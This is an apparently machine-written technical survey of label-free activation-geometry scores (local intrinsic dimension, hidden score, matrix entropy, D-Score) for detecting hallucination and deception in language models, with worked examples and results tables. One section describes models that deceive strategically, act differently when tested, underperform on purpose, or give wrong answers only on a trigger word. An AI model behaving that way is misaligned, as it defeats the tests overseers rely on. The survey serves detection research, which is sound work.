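# Label-free geometric signals in language-model activations for detecting hallucination and deception

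## Reading truthfulness from activations without labels

Large language models sometimes produce text that is fluent but false. Researchers call a false or unsupported output a hallucination, whatever its cause, and reserve "deception" for output that misleads although the model represents the truth. The usual way to catch either is to check the text against outside sources or with a second model. Other methods examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an answer. These numbers define points and paths in a space with thousands of dimensions, and several methods use their shape (how widely the points spread, how many directions they fill, how far one attempt lands from the next) to score how far to trust the answer. These methods are label-free, meaning they are not trained on examples marked true or false.

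### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents it as a vector, a long list of numbers called the activation or hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta often used in this literature, has 32 layers, and its activation vectors have 4,096 entries.

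A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, write the step for token *i* at layer *l* as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the activation, a is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and m is the output of a small network that works on each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

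At each layer, an answer of *m* tokens yields a matrix with one row per token and one column per activation entry. For a 12-token answer, Llama-3.1-8B produces a 12-by-4,096 matrix at each of its 32 layers, or about 1.6 million numbers in total. Methods differ in how much of this data they keep. Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, use only the last token's vector from a middle layer, reasoning that it contains information from the earlier tokens. Other methods average the rows or use the whole matrix.

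In teacher forcing, researchers feed a model prewritten text and record its activations as it processes the text. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) used this technique with arithmetic problems such as 46 × 53, shifting the correct answer of 2438 by a chosen amount and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. The technique gives clean comparisons, but it assumes that a model processing a falsehood is in much the same state as a model producing one. That assumption seems safer for arithmetic errors than for lies, because whatever leads a model to lie happens before the lie appears in the text.

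### Four ways to answer "Sydney"

Huan and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Australia?", to which the correct answer is Canberra. A model can arrive at the wrong answer "Sydney" in four quite different ways.

Training may have left the model with no firm link between Australia and any capital, so it answers with the name of a large Australian city. If asked again, it might well answer Melbourne.

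Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, point out that a model trained to imitate human text can pick up common human misconceptions. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give that answer every time, and nothing in its activations will conflict with it.

A language model can give a wrong answer even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) isolates cases where the model has this knowledge but answers the test prompt incorrectly, with certainty above a set threshold. *HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by the same two properties, whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is. These properties don't always match, so uncertainty is a poor proxy for missing knowledge.

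A model may also know the truth and mislead on purpose. Huan and colleagues imagine a sales agent that fully knows a product's weaknesses but lies to customers about them to make sales. In their cruder laboratory version, they put "Tell a lie" before the question about Australia.

How much an internal score could detect depends on how the false claim arose. *D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026), a paper about one such score, counts an error as "model-internal" only if an ideal reader with access to everything the model computes would give the false claim a low probability of being true. Deliberate lies should meet that test, and so should many errors made when the model has the correct information. A guess may meet it if the model's computation reflects that it lacks the answer. A falsehood the model learned as fact does not meet it, so a score that measures conflict inside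 the model would have no conflict to detect.

Deliberate deception matters most for safety because it can undermine the tests used to detect it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) contrasts it with flattery, which harms users but which developers can measure and reduce through training. A model that deceives strategically and can tell when it is being tested may act helpful during testing and differently afterwards, or underperform on purpose to hide its capabilities. Training based on those tests then corrects only the behavior the model chooses to reveal.

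Checking outputs may not help much, because a well-made lie reads like an honest answer. Follow-up questions quickly expose a guess, but they don't reliably expose a lie, because a model can keep its answers consistent with the lie. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) sets up a simple version of this problem with two models. One learns the right answers and gives wrong ones only when a trigger word appears. The other learns only the same wrong answers. Their outputs match on a triggered question, but only the first model is withholding a right answer it has learned. Any method that tells the two apart has to use something other than the text.

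### Probes, and why people want to do without labels

The established way to read truthfulness from activations is to train a small classifier called a probe. Researchers collect activations from many answers, mark each answer true or false, and fit the probe's weights to these labels. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight, adds up the results, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the answer is true. A trained probe takes almost no compute to run.

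Truthfulness labels are expensive to collect. Du, Xiao and Li (2024) note in *HaloScope* that people have to check many outputs by hand, and have to keep doing it as models and their outputs change. Burns and colleagues also point out that on harder subjects, human judges may not be able to tell which answers are correct.

A probe may also learn the quirks of its training set. Yin and colleagues argue that the "truth directions" probes find change with the task, layer and prompt style. In their tests, a probe trained on 3,000 labelled answers did worse than their own label-free score. But in *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and the same kind of probe beat the label-free activation scores on question answering by a wide margin. Both teams trained the probe on the kind of data they tested it on, so transfer cannot explain the disagreement, though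 the choice of model, layer and training recipe might. For now, the concern about transfer is a good reason to test probes on unfamiliar data but only a weak reason to abandon them.

A more basic obstacle for deception is that nobody can yet reliably label a model's beliefs and goals, as Smith and colleagues argue. An annotator can mark "Sydney" as false, but can't reliably tell whether the model thought it was false and meant someone to believe it.

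### AUROC, and what happens when falsehoods are rare

Most papers in this field report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random false answer scores higher than a random true one. Suppose a detector gives three false answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four true answers the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer at 0.9 scores higher than all four true ones, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two. The false answer therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Some papers multiply the figure by 100.

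The chance that a detector's alarm is correct depends on how common falsehoods are, which AUROC does not reflect. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95, better than most in this literature, catches about 75% of false answers if the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of true ones. This assumes that the scores of true and false answers form two bell curves of equal width. When falsehoods are rare enough, most of the detector's alarms will still be false, because 5% of the true answers will outnumber 75% of the false ones.

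| False answers among 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 3,750 | 250 | 94% |
| 100 | about 75 | 495 | 13% |

Both rows use the same detector. Test sets often resemble the first row, but deliberate lies by a deployed model would hopefully be even rarer than in the second.

Raimondi and colleagues report much weaker detection, with an AUROC of 0.67 for their score with Llama-3-8B on model-written passages that people had annotated for factual errors. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the score caught 18% of the passages with errors. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 answers were false, about one alarm in 28 would be correct.

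### Where labels come back in

A score is "label-free" if its formula uses no labels. Turning the formula into a detector requires several more choices, and researchers often use labels to make them.

Choosing which layer to use can require labels. Yeats and colleagues compute each score at all 32 layers and report the highest AUROC, which requires knowing which answers were false. The best layers were 30 and 31 on arithmetic, but mostly layer 16 on history questions. Picking the best of 32 layers can also make a weak score look better than it is, since some layer will do well by luck. Raimondi and colleagues also report the best layer for each model, but they say that a deployed detector should fix its layer on separate calibration data and that their results change little with the choice. Yin and colleagues choose a layer without labels. They sum the intrinsic dimensions of all answers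 at each layer, find the layer where this sum peaks, and use the next layer up.

Orientation is easier to overlook. Someone has to decide whether a high or a low score means falsehood, and the wrong choice turns the AUROC of 0.75 in the example above into 0.25. Burns and colleagues face this problem with their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which completes each yes-no question with both answers and looks for a direction in activation space along which the two come out as opposites. The method doesn't determine which end of that direction is "true". For their evaluation, they try both labellings and keep the more accurate one, though they also sketch a way to choose without labels. Li and colleagues use labelled training data to orient the same method.

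An orientation fixed in advance does not always hold either. EigenScore measures how far the activations of several sampled answers spread apart, and a wide spread counts as a warning sign. In tests by Du and colleagues with the model OPT-6.7B, it reached 0.70 on trivia questions but 0.42 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A plausible reason is that the model repeats misconceptions consistently, so its false answers agree. However, the TruthfulQA test had only about 200 questions, so some of the shortfall may be noise.

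Nyoma determines orientation by comparing an honest and a deceptive response to the same question and counting the one with the higher score as the lie. The individual responses are not labeled, but the rule depends on exactly one of the two being a lie, and a user with a single answer has no such guarantee.

A working detector also needs a threshold, the score at which it flags an output, although AUROC can be computed without one. Du and colleagues used 100 validation questions with known answers to choose the threshold, the layer and the number of directions for their method. When Li and colleagues rebuilt the method for their benchmark, they used the training set's labels to choose the number of directions, the orientation and the threshold. These choices make the detector less label-free than the idea behind its score.

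Some methods also compare an answer with a reference set of other answers. Yin and colleagues estimate the dimension around each answer from its 500 nearest neighbours in such a set, which needs no labels. Taking the neighbours from a different dataset changed the AUROC on trivia questions from 0.748 to between 0.724 and 0.765, and they noticed some gains when the neighbours came from a task the model was better at. The share of correct answers in the reference set may therefore matter, even when the answers are unlabelled. One of their analyses uses a reference set of only correct answers, which does require labels. Du and colleagues look for answers that lie far from the centre of the reference set, which makes sense if most of the answers in it are true.

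### The families of scores

The scores fall into six families. Only two of them can score an answer by itself: one measures spread and rank within the answer, and the other measures norms and movement between layers. Both can also score prewritten text, without any generation. Local intrinsic dimension and clustering also need a pool of answers to other questions, and the consistency methods need the same question completed with opposite answers. Sampling methods take more compute because the model has to answer the same question several times. Semantic entropy, a well-known related method, compares the meanings of the sampled texts and doesn't use activations.

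| Family | Examples | Input | Generations per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimension | the score of Yin and colleagues | one activation from the answer, plus activations from hundreds of other answers | one |
| Spread and rank within an answer | hidden score, matrix entropy, D-Score, residual rank | the tokens-by-dimensions matrix of one answer | one |
| Norms and movement between layers | length of an activation; change from layer to layer | activations of one answer at one or more layers | one |
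| Disagreement among samples | EigenScore | activations of several answers to the same question | several (five in Li and colleagues, ten in Du and colleagues) |
| Clustering and projection within a pool | HaloScope | one activation per answer, from a large unlabelled pool | one |
| Consistency between paired statements | CCS | activations of a contrast pair, the same question with opposite answers | none; the model reads two prewritten answers |

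## Local intrinsic dimension

A curled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but its intrinsic dimension is two because two numbers are enough to locate any point on it. Similarly, a language model's activation vectors have thousands of entries, but those it produces for real text may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations in 28 open models whose vectors have between 768 and 4,096 entries. Most of their estimates fell between 5 and 37.

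The dimension can differ from place to place, as in a sheet with a thread tied to it. Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is an estimate of the dimension around a single point. To score an answer's truthfulness, researchers take one of its activations and estimate the dimension of the cloud that other answers' activations form around it. They treat a high value as a sign of falsehood.

### From distances to a dimension

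The estimate is based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a circle quadruples its area, so the larger circle should contain about four times as many points. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, and in ten dimensions the factor is 1,024. In general, the number of points grows as the radius to the power *m*, where *m* is the dimension, provided the points are equally dense throughout the neighbourhood.

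Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel built an estimator on this idea in 2004. Write Q_j for the distance from a point to its *j*-th nearest neighbour, and *T* for the number of neighbours. Given that a neighbour lies within Q_T, the chance that it also lies within a smaller distance *t* is (t/Q_T)^m. The probability density at distance Q_j is the derivative of this, m·Q_j^(m−1)/Q_T^m. Multiplying the densities for the T−1 nearer neighbours and taking the logarithm gives

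log L(m) = (T−1)·log m + (m−1)·Σ log Q_j − m·(T−1)·log Q_T

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the *m* that makes the observed distances most probable. At that value the derivative is zero, which means

(T−1)/m = Σ log(Q_T/Q_j)

The estimated dimension is therefore the inverse of the mean of log(Q_T/Q_j) over the T−1 nearer neighbours.

Suppose a point's five nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ratios 6/2, 6/3, 6/4 and 6/5 have natural logarithms of 1.10, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18. Their mean is 0.595, and the inverse of that mean, about 1.7, is the estimated dimension. If the distances are 5, 5.4, 5.7, 5.9 and 6, the mean drops to 0.089 and the estimate rises to about 11.2. In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies near its edge, so the neighbours are almost the same distance from the point.

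The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged. Adding ten to every distance in the first set gives 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, which raises the estimate from 1.7 to 5.8 although the gaps between neighbours stay the same. An isolated point can therefore get a high estimate even when its neighbours all lie along a simple line.

### The score of Yin and colleagues

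Yin and colleagues proposed LID as a truthfulness score because they expected true answers to vary in fewer directions than false ones. They expected true answers to stay close to human language, which is highly structured. They suspected that a false answer mixes the human language of the prompt with text from the model's own, more complex distribution, and so varies in more directions.

They use the last token's activation one layer after total LID peaks. They chose this layer because detection accuracy on their four datasets rose and fell with total LID, but one or two layers later. They therefore needed labelled results to find the rule, though not to apply it.

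The estimator assumes even density, which is unlikely in real activations, so Yin and colleagues add a "distance-aware" correction that Gomtsyan and colleagues published in 2019. They compute LID for several neighbourhood sizes on resampled versions of the dataset, then fit a polynomial relating the estimates to the distance Q_T. The fit gives less weight to estimates that vary a lot between resamples. The corrected LID is the value of the fitted curve at distance zero, which in effect extrapolates to an infinitely small neighbourhood. On artificial data with a true dimension of 20, the plain estimator gave 15.5 and the corrected one 20.3.

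The main test used Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 2,000 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HotpotQA, CoQA and TydiQA. Only the last two include a passage to read with each question. The strongest competing method, semantic entropy, needed ten sampled answers per question, compared with one for LID.

| AUROC | LID, 7B | Semantic entropy, 7B | LID, 13B | Semantic entropy, 13B |
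|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| TydiQA | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.775 | 0.736 |
| HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.708 |
| Average of the four | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.736 |
| TriviaQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA, five examples in the prompt | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

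LID leads in every row where the prompt has no worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, a common way to use a base model, the lead nearly disappears and in one case reverses, though LID still uses less compute.

Using neighbours from a different dataset reduced AUROC only slightly on the other three datasets, as it did on TriviaQA. The largest loss was 0.039, on CoQA with neighbours from HotpotQA. However, a fixed threshold that works for TriviaQA would flag many correct answers about CoQA passages. In a check on 1,000 samples, the plain estimator gave a local intrinsic dimension of 12.4 for false TriviaQA answers and 14.5 for true CoQA answers.

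### Do false answers mix two sources?

To test their explanation, Yin and colleagues compared human-written reference answers from TriviaQA with the model's false answers at each position in the text. LID was lower throughout the reference answers, and it dropped sharply towards the end only in the reference answers.

They also gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. One question was who played the title role in the Flint films. The correct answer is James Coburn. The model answered "John Cusack" on its own, and when forced to start with "James", it continued with "Garner". At the last token, LID was 4.8 for "James Coburn", 5.1 for "John Cusack" and 7.0 for "James Garner". In all five examples they print, the answer with the forced opening had the highest LID at the last token.

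Both experiments confound truth with authorship. A detector has to separate a model's true answers from its false ones, and both reply to the same human-written prompts, so both mix human and model text. The hypothesis can explain detection only if the model's true answers resemble human text more than its false ones do, and neither experiment shows that. Some of the mixtures are also strange strings, such as "ZIP PER1" where the correct answer was "ZIP fastener", and strangeness alone might raise LID.

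Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, also makes LID harder to interpret. Yin and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B for 3,000 steps on 756 tasks and measured it every 300 steps. Accuracy on TriviaQA and TydiQA improved, and total LID tended to rise with it. On TriviaQA, both dipped at steps 600 and 1,800. So a high LID suggests a false answer when comparing answers from the same model, but it accompanied higher accuracy when comparing checkpoints. These findings are compatible, but a threshold set before tuning would be out of date afterwards. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) cites a related result by Doimo and colleagues, in which supervised fine-tuning generally produced a higher dimension than putting examples in the prompt.

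### The rise and fall across layers

Estimates of dimension usually rise through the early layers and then fall, a shape Yin and colleagues call a hunchback. Joshi and colleagues looked for this shape using multiple-choice questions. They found a clear hump in what the small per-token network adds at each layer (the term *m* in the formula for the residual stream) and a smoother curve in the residual stream itself. They also converted each layer's activation directly into token probabilities to see how early the correct option became the most probable. On science and mathematics questions, the sharpest jump in accuracy always came after the peak in dimension.

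Joshi and colleagues lean towards interpreting this as the model gathering information and then compressing it into a decision, though they call the evidence correlational. Dimension was a poor predictor of whether a model would be right. In the Llama family, a lower dimension at the final layer was associated with higher accuracy, but the strength of the association varied widely between datasets. There was no correlation across all the models that beat the baseline.

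A more basic objection is that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. This is because the usual components of a neural network stretch distances by at most some fixed factor. Such a map can bend or flatten a sheet but cannot turn it into a solid block. For language models, the true dimension is zero, because a finite vocabulary allows only a countable set of activations and any countable set has dimension zero.

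Yet the estimates do rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Schulte and Rügamer attribute this to activations moving apart through the early layers, which increases the distances to near and far neighbours by similar amounts. The ratios then approach one and the estimate goes up, as it did when the distances 2 to 6 became 12 to 16. They also found that the estimates closely follow the entropy of the activations' eigenvalues, which measures how evenly the variation spreads over different directions.

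Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are biased and argue that only comparisons matter. This is reasonable for detection, because a score can separate true from false answers even if it does not measure intrinsic dimension. But the proposed explanation for the separation, that false answers lie on a more complicated surface, loses much of its support if the estimates do not track the surface's dimension.

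### How local is the score?

A neighbourhood of 500 answers covers a quarter of the 2,000-answer pool. As Yin and colleagues increased the number of neighbours, AUROC rose and peaked as the neighbourhood approached the whole dataset. The dimension estimates fell, within a range of 6 to 30.

At that extreme, every answer's neighbours are all the other answers, and the score compares the distance to the farthest one with the distances to the rest. An answer inside a dense group is close to some answers and far from others, so its score is low. An answer far from every group is at a similar distance from all the others, so its score is high. The best-performing version of LID therefore seems to measure mostly how isolated an answer is, and little about the local surface.

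The HotpotQA results are evidence against the simplest form of this explanation, in which true answers make up the bulk and false ones are outliers. Llama-2-7B answered only 26% of those questions correctly, so most answers were false, yet high LID still indicated falsehood with an AUROC of 0.708. Perhaps true answers sit close together even as a minority, while false ones scatter. Scoring the same answers by their plain distance from the pool's average would help separate these possibilities. Some local information may also matter, since the distance-aware correction, which extrapolates to a tiny neighbourhood, raised the averages by about 0.01.

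Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, worked out when an estimate of this kind stops being local. They collected sets of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that end in a noun, varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000, and used the activation of the final noun. Activations of the same word tend to cluster. If *N* passages end in *n* equally common words, each word has a cluster of *N/n* points. A neighbourhood smaller than this can stay inside one cluster, in which case the estimate reflects how that word's activation varies with context, but a larger neighbourhood must include other words, so the estimate reflects how the vocabulary spreads out.

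The change comes at n = N/k, where *k* is the number of neighbours. This formula has no adjustable parameters and held in all eight models Osman and colleagues tried. They also confirmed it on Qwen3-8B with Levina and Bickel's estimator. Comparisons can reverse across this threshold, as sets with fewer different words had the higher dimension below it and sets with more had the higher dimension above it. Prepositions had a higher dimension than nouns when they matched the two at 25 words with 400 passages each, although nouns had appeared higher at first.

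For the pools of Yin and colleagues, the formula gives 2,000/500, or 4. Answers to trivia questions are mostly names and end in far more than four different tokens, so the neighbourhoods must usually have extended well beyond any one token's cluster. But if many answers ended in the same punctuation mark, such as a full stop, their last activations could form one large cluster, and the estimate for those answers would be local again. Differences in LID could then reflect how an answer ends and have little to do with whether it is true.

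### Choosing a layer by its dimension

Researchers have also used the shape of the dimension curve to guide which layer a detector should read. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe at each layer and asked which criterion would pick a good layer without testing them all. The best layer was always somewhere in the middle of the network, but its exact position depended on the model and the dataset.

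The comparison covers six existing criteria for choosing a layer. RankMe picks the layer where the pool of answers spreads over the most directions, and curvature picks the one where the path from token to token bends least. A third criterion uses the probe's loss on validation data. Two more use the gradients that adjust the probe's weights, one measuring their size relative to the weights and the other their consistency. The last picks the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension. The table shows the probe's average AUROC on five question-answering datasets at the layer each criterion chose.

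| Criterion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| Curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 |
| Validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 |
| Relative gradient size | 0.688 | 0.771 |
| Gradient consistency | 0.603 | 0.744 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| First effective peak of intrinsic dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 |

The highest dimension often misleads because many curves have two peaks, one in the middle layers and a taller one near the output. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the first peak that lasts:

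1. Estimate the dimension at every layer with TwoNN, an estimator that uses only the ratio between the distances to the second and the first neighbour.
2. List the local peaks, starting from the early layers.
3. Discard a peak if the dimension, after its initial dip, climbs without a break to the end of a window (seven layers in most tests) and finishes above the peak.
4. Take the first peak that remains, or the earliest one if none does.

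If the window is three layers and successive layers have dimensions of 8, 12, 11, 13, 15, 14, 12 and 10, the rule rejects the first peak, 12, because the next three values rise to 15. It selects the layer with dimension 15 instead.

The first-effective-peak rule scored about 0.04 higher on Llama and 0.05 higher on Mistral than taking the highest dimension. Validation loss did practically as well on questions, but it needs labels and a trained probe at every layer. It did worse on summaries, averaging 0.712 on Mistral against 0.771 for the first effective peak. Computing the dimensions for all 32 layers of Llama took about 10 seconds.

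Although the rule chooses a layer without labels, these gains come from a supervised probe trained on that layer with 9,000 labelled answers. The rule is useful for people who train probes, but the gains are not evidence that LID itself detects falsehood.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier peak reflects abstract meaning, and the later one surface details that return as the model prepares its next token. Osman and colleagues explain at least some late peaks differently. Clusters of the same word loosen in the last layers, so a neighbourhood that only just fitted inside one cluster now includes other words, and the dimension estimate jumps. Both explanations support skipping the late peak.

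### Results on newer models

LID itself has done badly in later tests. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline on test sets of 7,405 to 10,000 questions, keeping the original layer rule. It averaged 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.499 and 0.497, no better than guessing, whereas Yin and colleagues had reached 0.771 with Llama-2-7B.

Noisy endings could explain the low scores on this Llama model. It often keeps writing after it has answered, repeating itself or drifting off the subject, and the last token is then part of that extra text. Wang and colleagues tested this by cutting off every answer after its first sentence. On Llama, this raised the score for semantic entropy from 0.531 to 0.749 and for EigenScore from 0.550 to 0.776, but for LID only from 0.530 to 0.584. On Mistral, which usually stops after a sentence, LID's score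 barely changed.

The layer rule probably accounts for some of the shortfall. Wang and colleagues found a relatively large gap between LID's accuracy at the layer the rule chose and its accuracy at the best layer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Mistral-7B's estimated dimension jumps from 25 at layer 25 to more than 80 in the last three of its 32 layers. In such a model, choosing "one layer after the peak" would mean using a layer at the very end of the network.

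Cho and colleagues also scored prewritten answers to TruthfulQA's misconception questions by their local dimension. The AUROC was 0.547 on GPT-2, 0.578 on Mistral-7B and 0.590 on Llama-3.2-1B, while their best supervised methods reached 0.757, 0.890 and 0.881 on the same models. Their neighbourhoods held only 5 to 20 answers, so their score was much more local than the original. Cho and colleagues found that correct and incorrect answers differ mainly in the average position of their activations, and hardly in how densely they cluster. If that holds generally, a strictly local score has little to detect. A score with very large neighbourhoods might still pick up a difference in position, which would fit the finding that accuracy peaked when the neighbourhood was almost the whole dataset.

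A smaller test of a variant gave erratic results. *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection* (Shamsi, 2026) applied the estimator to the paths that activations trace during generation in two vision-language models. It scored 0.725, 0.470 and 0.511 on three combinations of model and dataset, each with only 60 test questions.

Nobody has yet isolated why the later results differ from the original. The labels alone are an unlikely explanation. Yin and colleagues marked answers by word overlap, which is a crude method, but LID still reached an AUROC of 0.781 on TriviaQA when a model that judges meaning did the marking. Instruction tuning is a more likely cause, since it shifts LID and most of the later tests used tuned models, but it can't explain every failure because LID also failed on GPT-2, a base model. Rerunning the original code on Llama-2 and its instruction-tuned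 version, with the same questions and labels, would test the effect of tuning with little effort. For now, the AUROC of around 0.75 is best read as specific to Llama-2, and LID will probably perform closer to chance on current models.

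## Spread and rank of the states within one answer

Local intrinsic dimension requires a pool of other answers and uses only one activation from the answer being scored. Other scores need only one text and one pass through the model. They take the activations of every token at a layer and measure how much space these vectors take up or how many directions they span. A few related scores use the model's attention weights instead.

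### Volume, evenness and rank

At a given layer, a text of *m* tokens produces a matrix H with one row per token. Multiplying H by its transpose gives the Gram matrix G, an *m*-by-*m* table of the inner products between the token vectors. The diagonal holds each vector's squared length. Each other entry is large when its two vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they are perpendicular.

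Suppose a text has two tokens, with vectors (3, 0) and (1, 2). Their squared lengths are 9 and 5 and their inner product is 3, so the determinant of G is 9 × 5 − 3 × 3 = 36. Its square root, 6, is the area of the parallelogram with the two vectors as sides. For three tokens, the square root is the volume of a slanted box, and for more tokens it is the equivalent volume in higher dimensions. The volume grows when the vectors get longer or point in more varied directions. It is zero if any vector is a linear combination of the others.

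Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, turned this volume into a hallucination score, the hidden score:

hidden score = (1/m) · log det G

The singular values of H, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, also give the hidden score. Each one measures how far the token vectors together extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Their squares, λ_i = σ_i², are the eigenvalues of G. The determinant of G is the product of these eigenvalues, so the hidden score is the average of log λ_i.

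Matrix entropy measures how equal the eigenvalues are. It is −Σ q_i log q_i, where q_i is the i-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. It is zero if all the vectors lie along one direction and log *m* if they extend equally in *m* directions.

The D-Score of Raimondi and colleagues is the number of singular values for which σ₁/σ_i is at most τ, a tolerance the user sets. Residual rank, which Nyoma uses as a sign of lying, is another summary of the same singular values.

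The table applies the three scores to small sets of singular values, with τ = 5.

| Singular values | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 80, 40, 20, 10 | 6.68 | 0.72 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 2.08 | 1.19 | 4 |
| 8, 4, 2, 0.01 | −0.22 | 0.67 | 3 |

The second row uses the first row's activations multiplied by 10. Multiplying the activations by *c* multiplies each eigenvalue by *c*², which adds 2 log *c* to each logarithm and so to the hidden score. Matrix entropy and the D-Score depend only on ratios, in which *c* cancels out. If a falsehood changed only the length of the activations, the hidden score would therefore change but the other two would not. The hidden score also can't be compared directly between layers or models whose activations differ in size.

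In the third row, the vectors fill the space more evenly, but the product of the singular values is still 64, so the hidden score doesn't change. Matrix entropy rises from 0.72 to 1.19, equivalent to going from about 2.1 equally strong directions to 3.3. In the last row, only the weakest direction shrinks. This barely affects matrix entropy and doesn't change the D-Score, which had already excluded that direction, but it lowers the hidden score below zero. One token whose vector is nearly a combination of the others can have this effect in a short text.

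### Why length and variety matter

Sriramanan and colleagues divide by the number of tokens to remove the explicit dependence on length, but an indirect dependence remains. The determinant of G is a product with one factor per token, and each factor is the squared distance from that token's vector to the space spanned by the earlier vectors. The hidden score is the average logarithm of these squared distances, so it measures how much each token adds to the earlier ones. A new token in a long text has more earlier vectors to overlap with, so it tends to add less. Repetition also lowers the score, so a list of unrelated names scores higher than a text that keeps returning to the same few words, whether or not the names are right.

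A simple case shows how differently the three scores respond. Suppose all token vectors have length one and every pair has an inner product of 0.5. With τ = 5 again, making the text ten times longer has these effects:

| | 10 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | −0.45 | −0.65 |
| Matrix entropy | 1.68 | 2.97 |
| D-Score | 10 | 1 |

Matrix entropy rises because there are more directions to spread over. The D-Score drops sharply because each extra token strengthens the direction that all the vectors share. The largest singular value grows from 2.3 to 7.1, while the others stay at 0.7 and so fall outside the tolerance. Real activations are less uniform, and extra tokens can add strong new directions, so a longer answer could raise or lower the D-Score. Raimondi and colleagues acknowledge that long, varied or complex texts may get high scores without being false. They suggest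 calibrating separate thresholds for texts of different lengths, but leave testing whether length explains part of their results to future work.

The prompt also affects the score, because Sriramanan and colleagues compute it over the prompt and the answer together. In a model whose tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the prompt's activations don't depend on the answer. If a 30-token answer follows 970 tokens of reference documents, 97% of the terms in the average are the same whether the answer is true or false.

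### Weak results for the hidden score

Sriramanan and colleagues justify the hidden score by noting that a model that gives a false answer will often give the true one if sampled again. They infer that the model is sensitive to false content, and they expect this sensitivity to affect how the token vectors relate to one another. This is a reason to look for some difference, but it doesn't predict whether the volume should grow or shrink. They treat a large volume as the warning sign.

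Sriramanan and colleagues ran their main test on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model-written passages in which people had marked errors of several kinds. They fed 167 passages with errors and 167 without to Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B by teacher forcing. The hidden score's AUROC was 0.584, 0.582 and 0.571, respectively. With this many passages, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03, so these results are only two to three standard errors above chance. The team used labels to pick the best layer, but the AUROC varied little between layers, so this choice probably did not inflate the results much.

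Results varied more between types of error. On Llama-2-7B, the hidden score reached 0.81 for passages with invented statements and 0.68 for those with wrong names or other entities, but only 0.56 for those with subjective claims. The invented set had only 120 passages, and the comparison doesn't rule out length or subject as the cause of these differences.

In another test, a model had inserted errors into texts that came with reference documents. The hidden score fell to 0.51, while a measure based on the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.77. The references may have obscured the signal, as in the 97% example. The score was also weak on the summaries in RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers and summaries in which people had marked unsupported passages. Computed from Llama-2-7B's activations, it had an AUROC of 0.54 on that model's own summaries and 0.59 to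 0.62 on those of Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and GPT-4. The lower result on its own summaries is a problem for using a model's activations to detect its own errors, although it may well arise because a model's own mistakes are more plausible to it than another model's.

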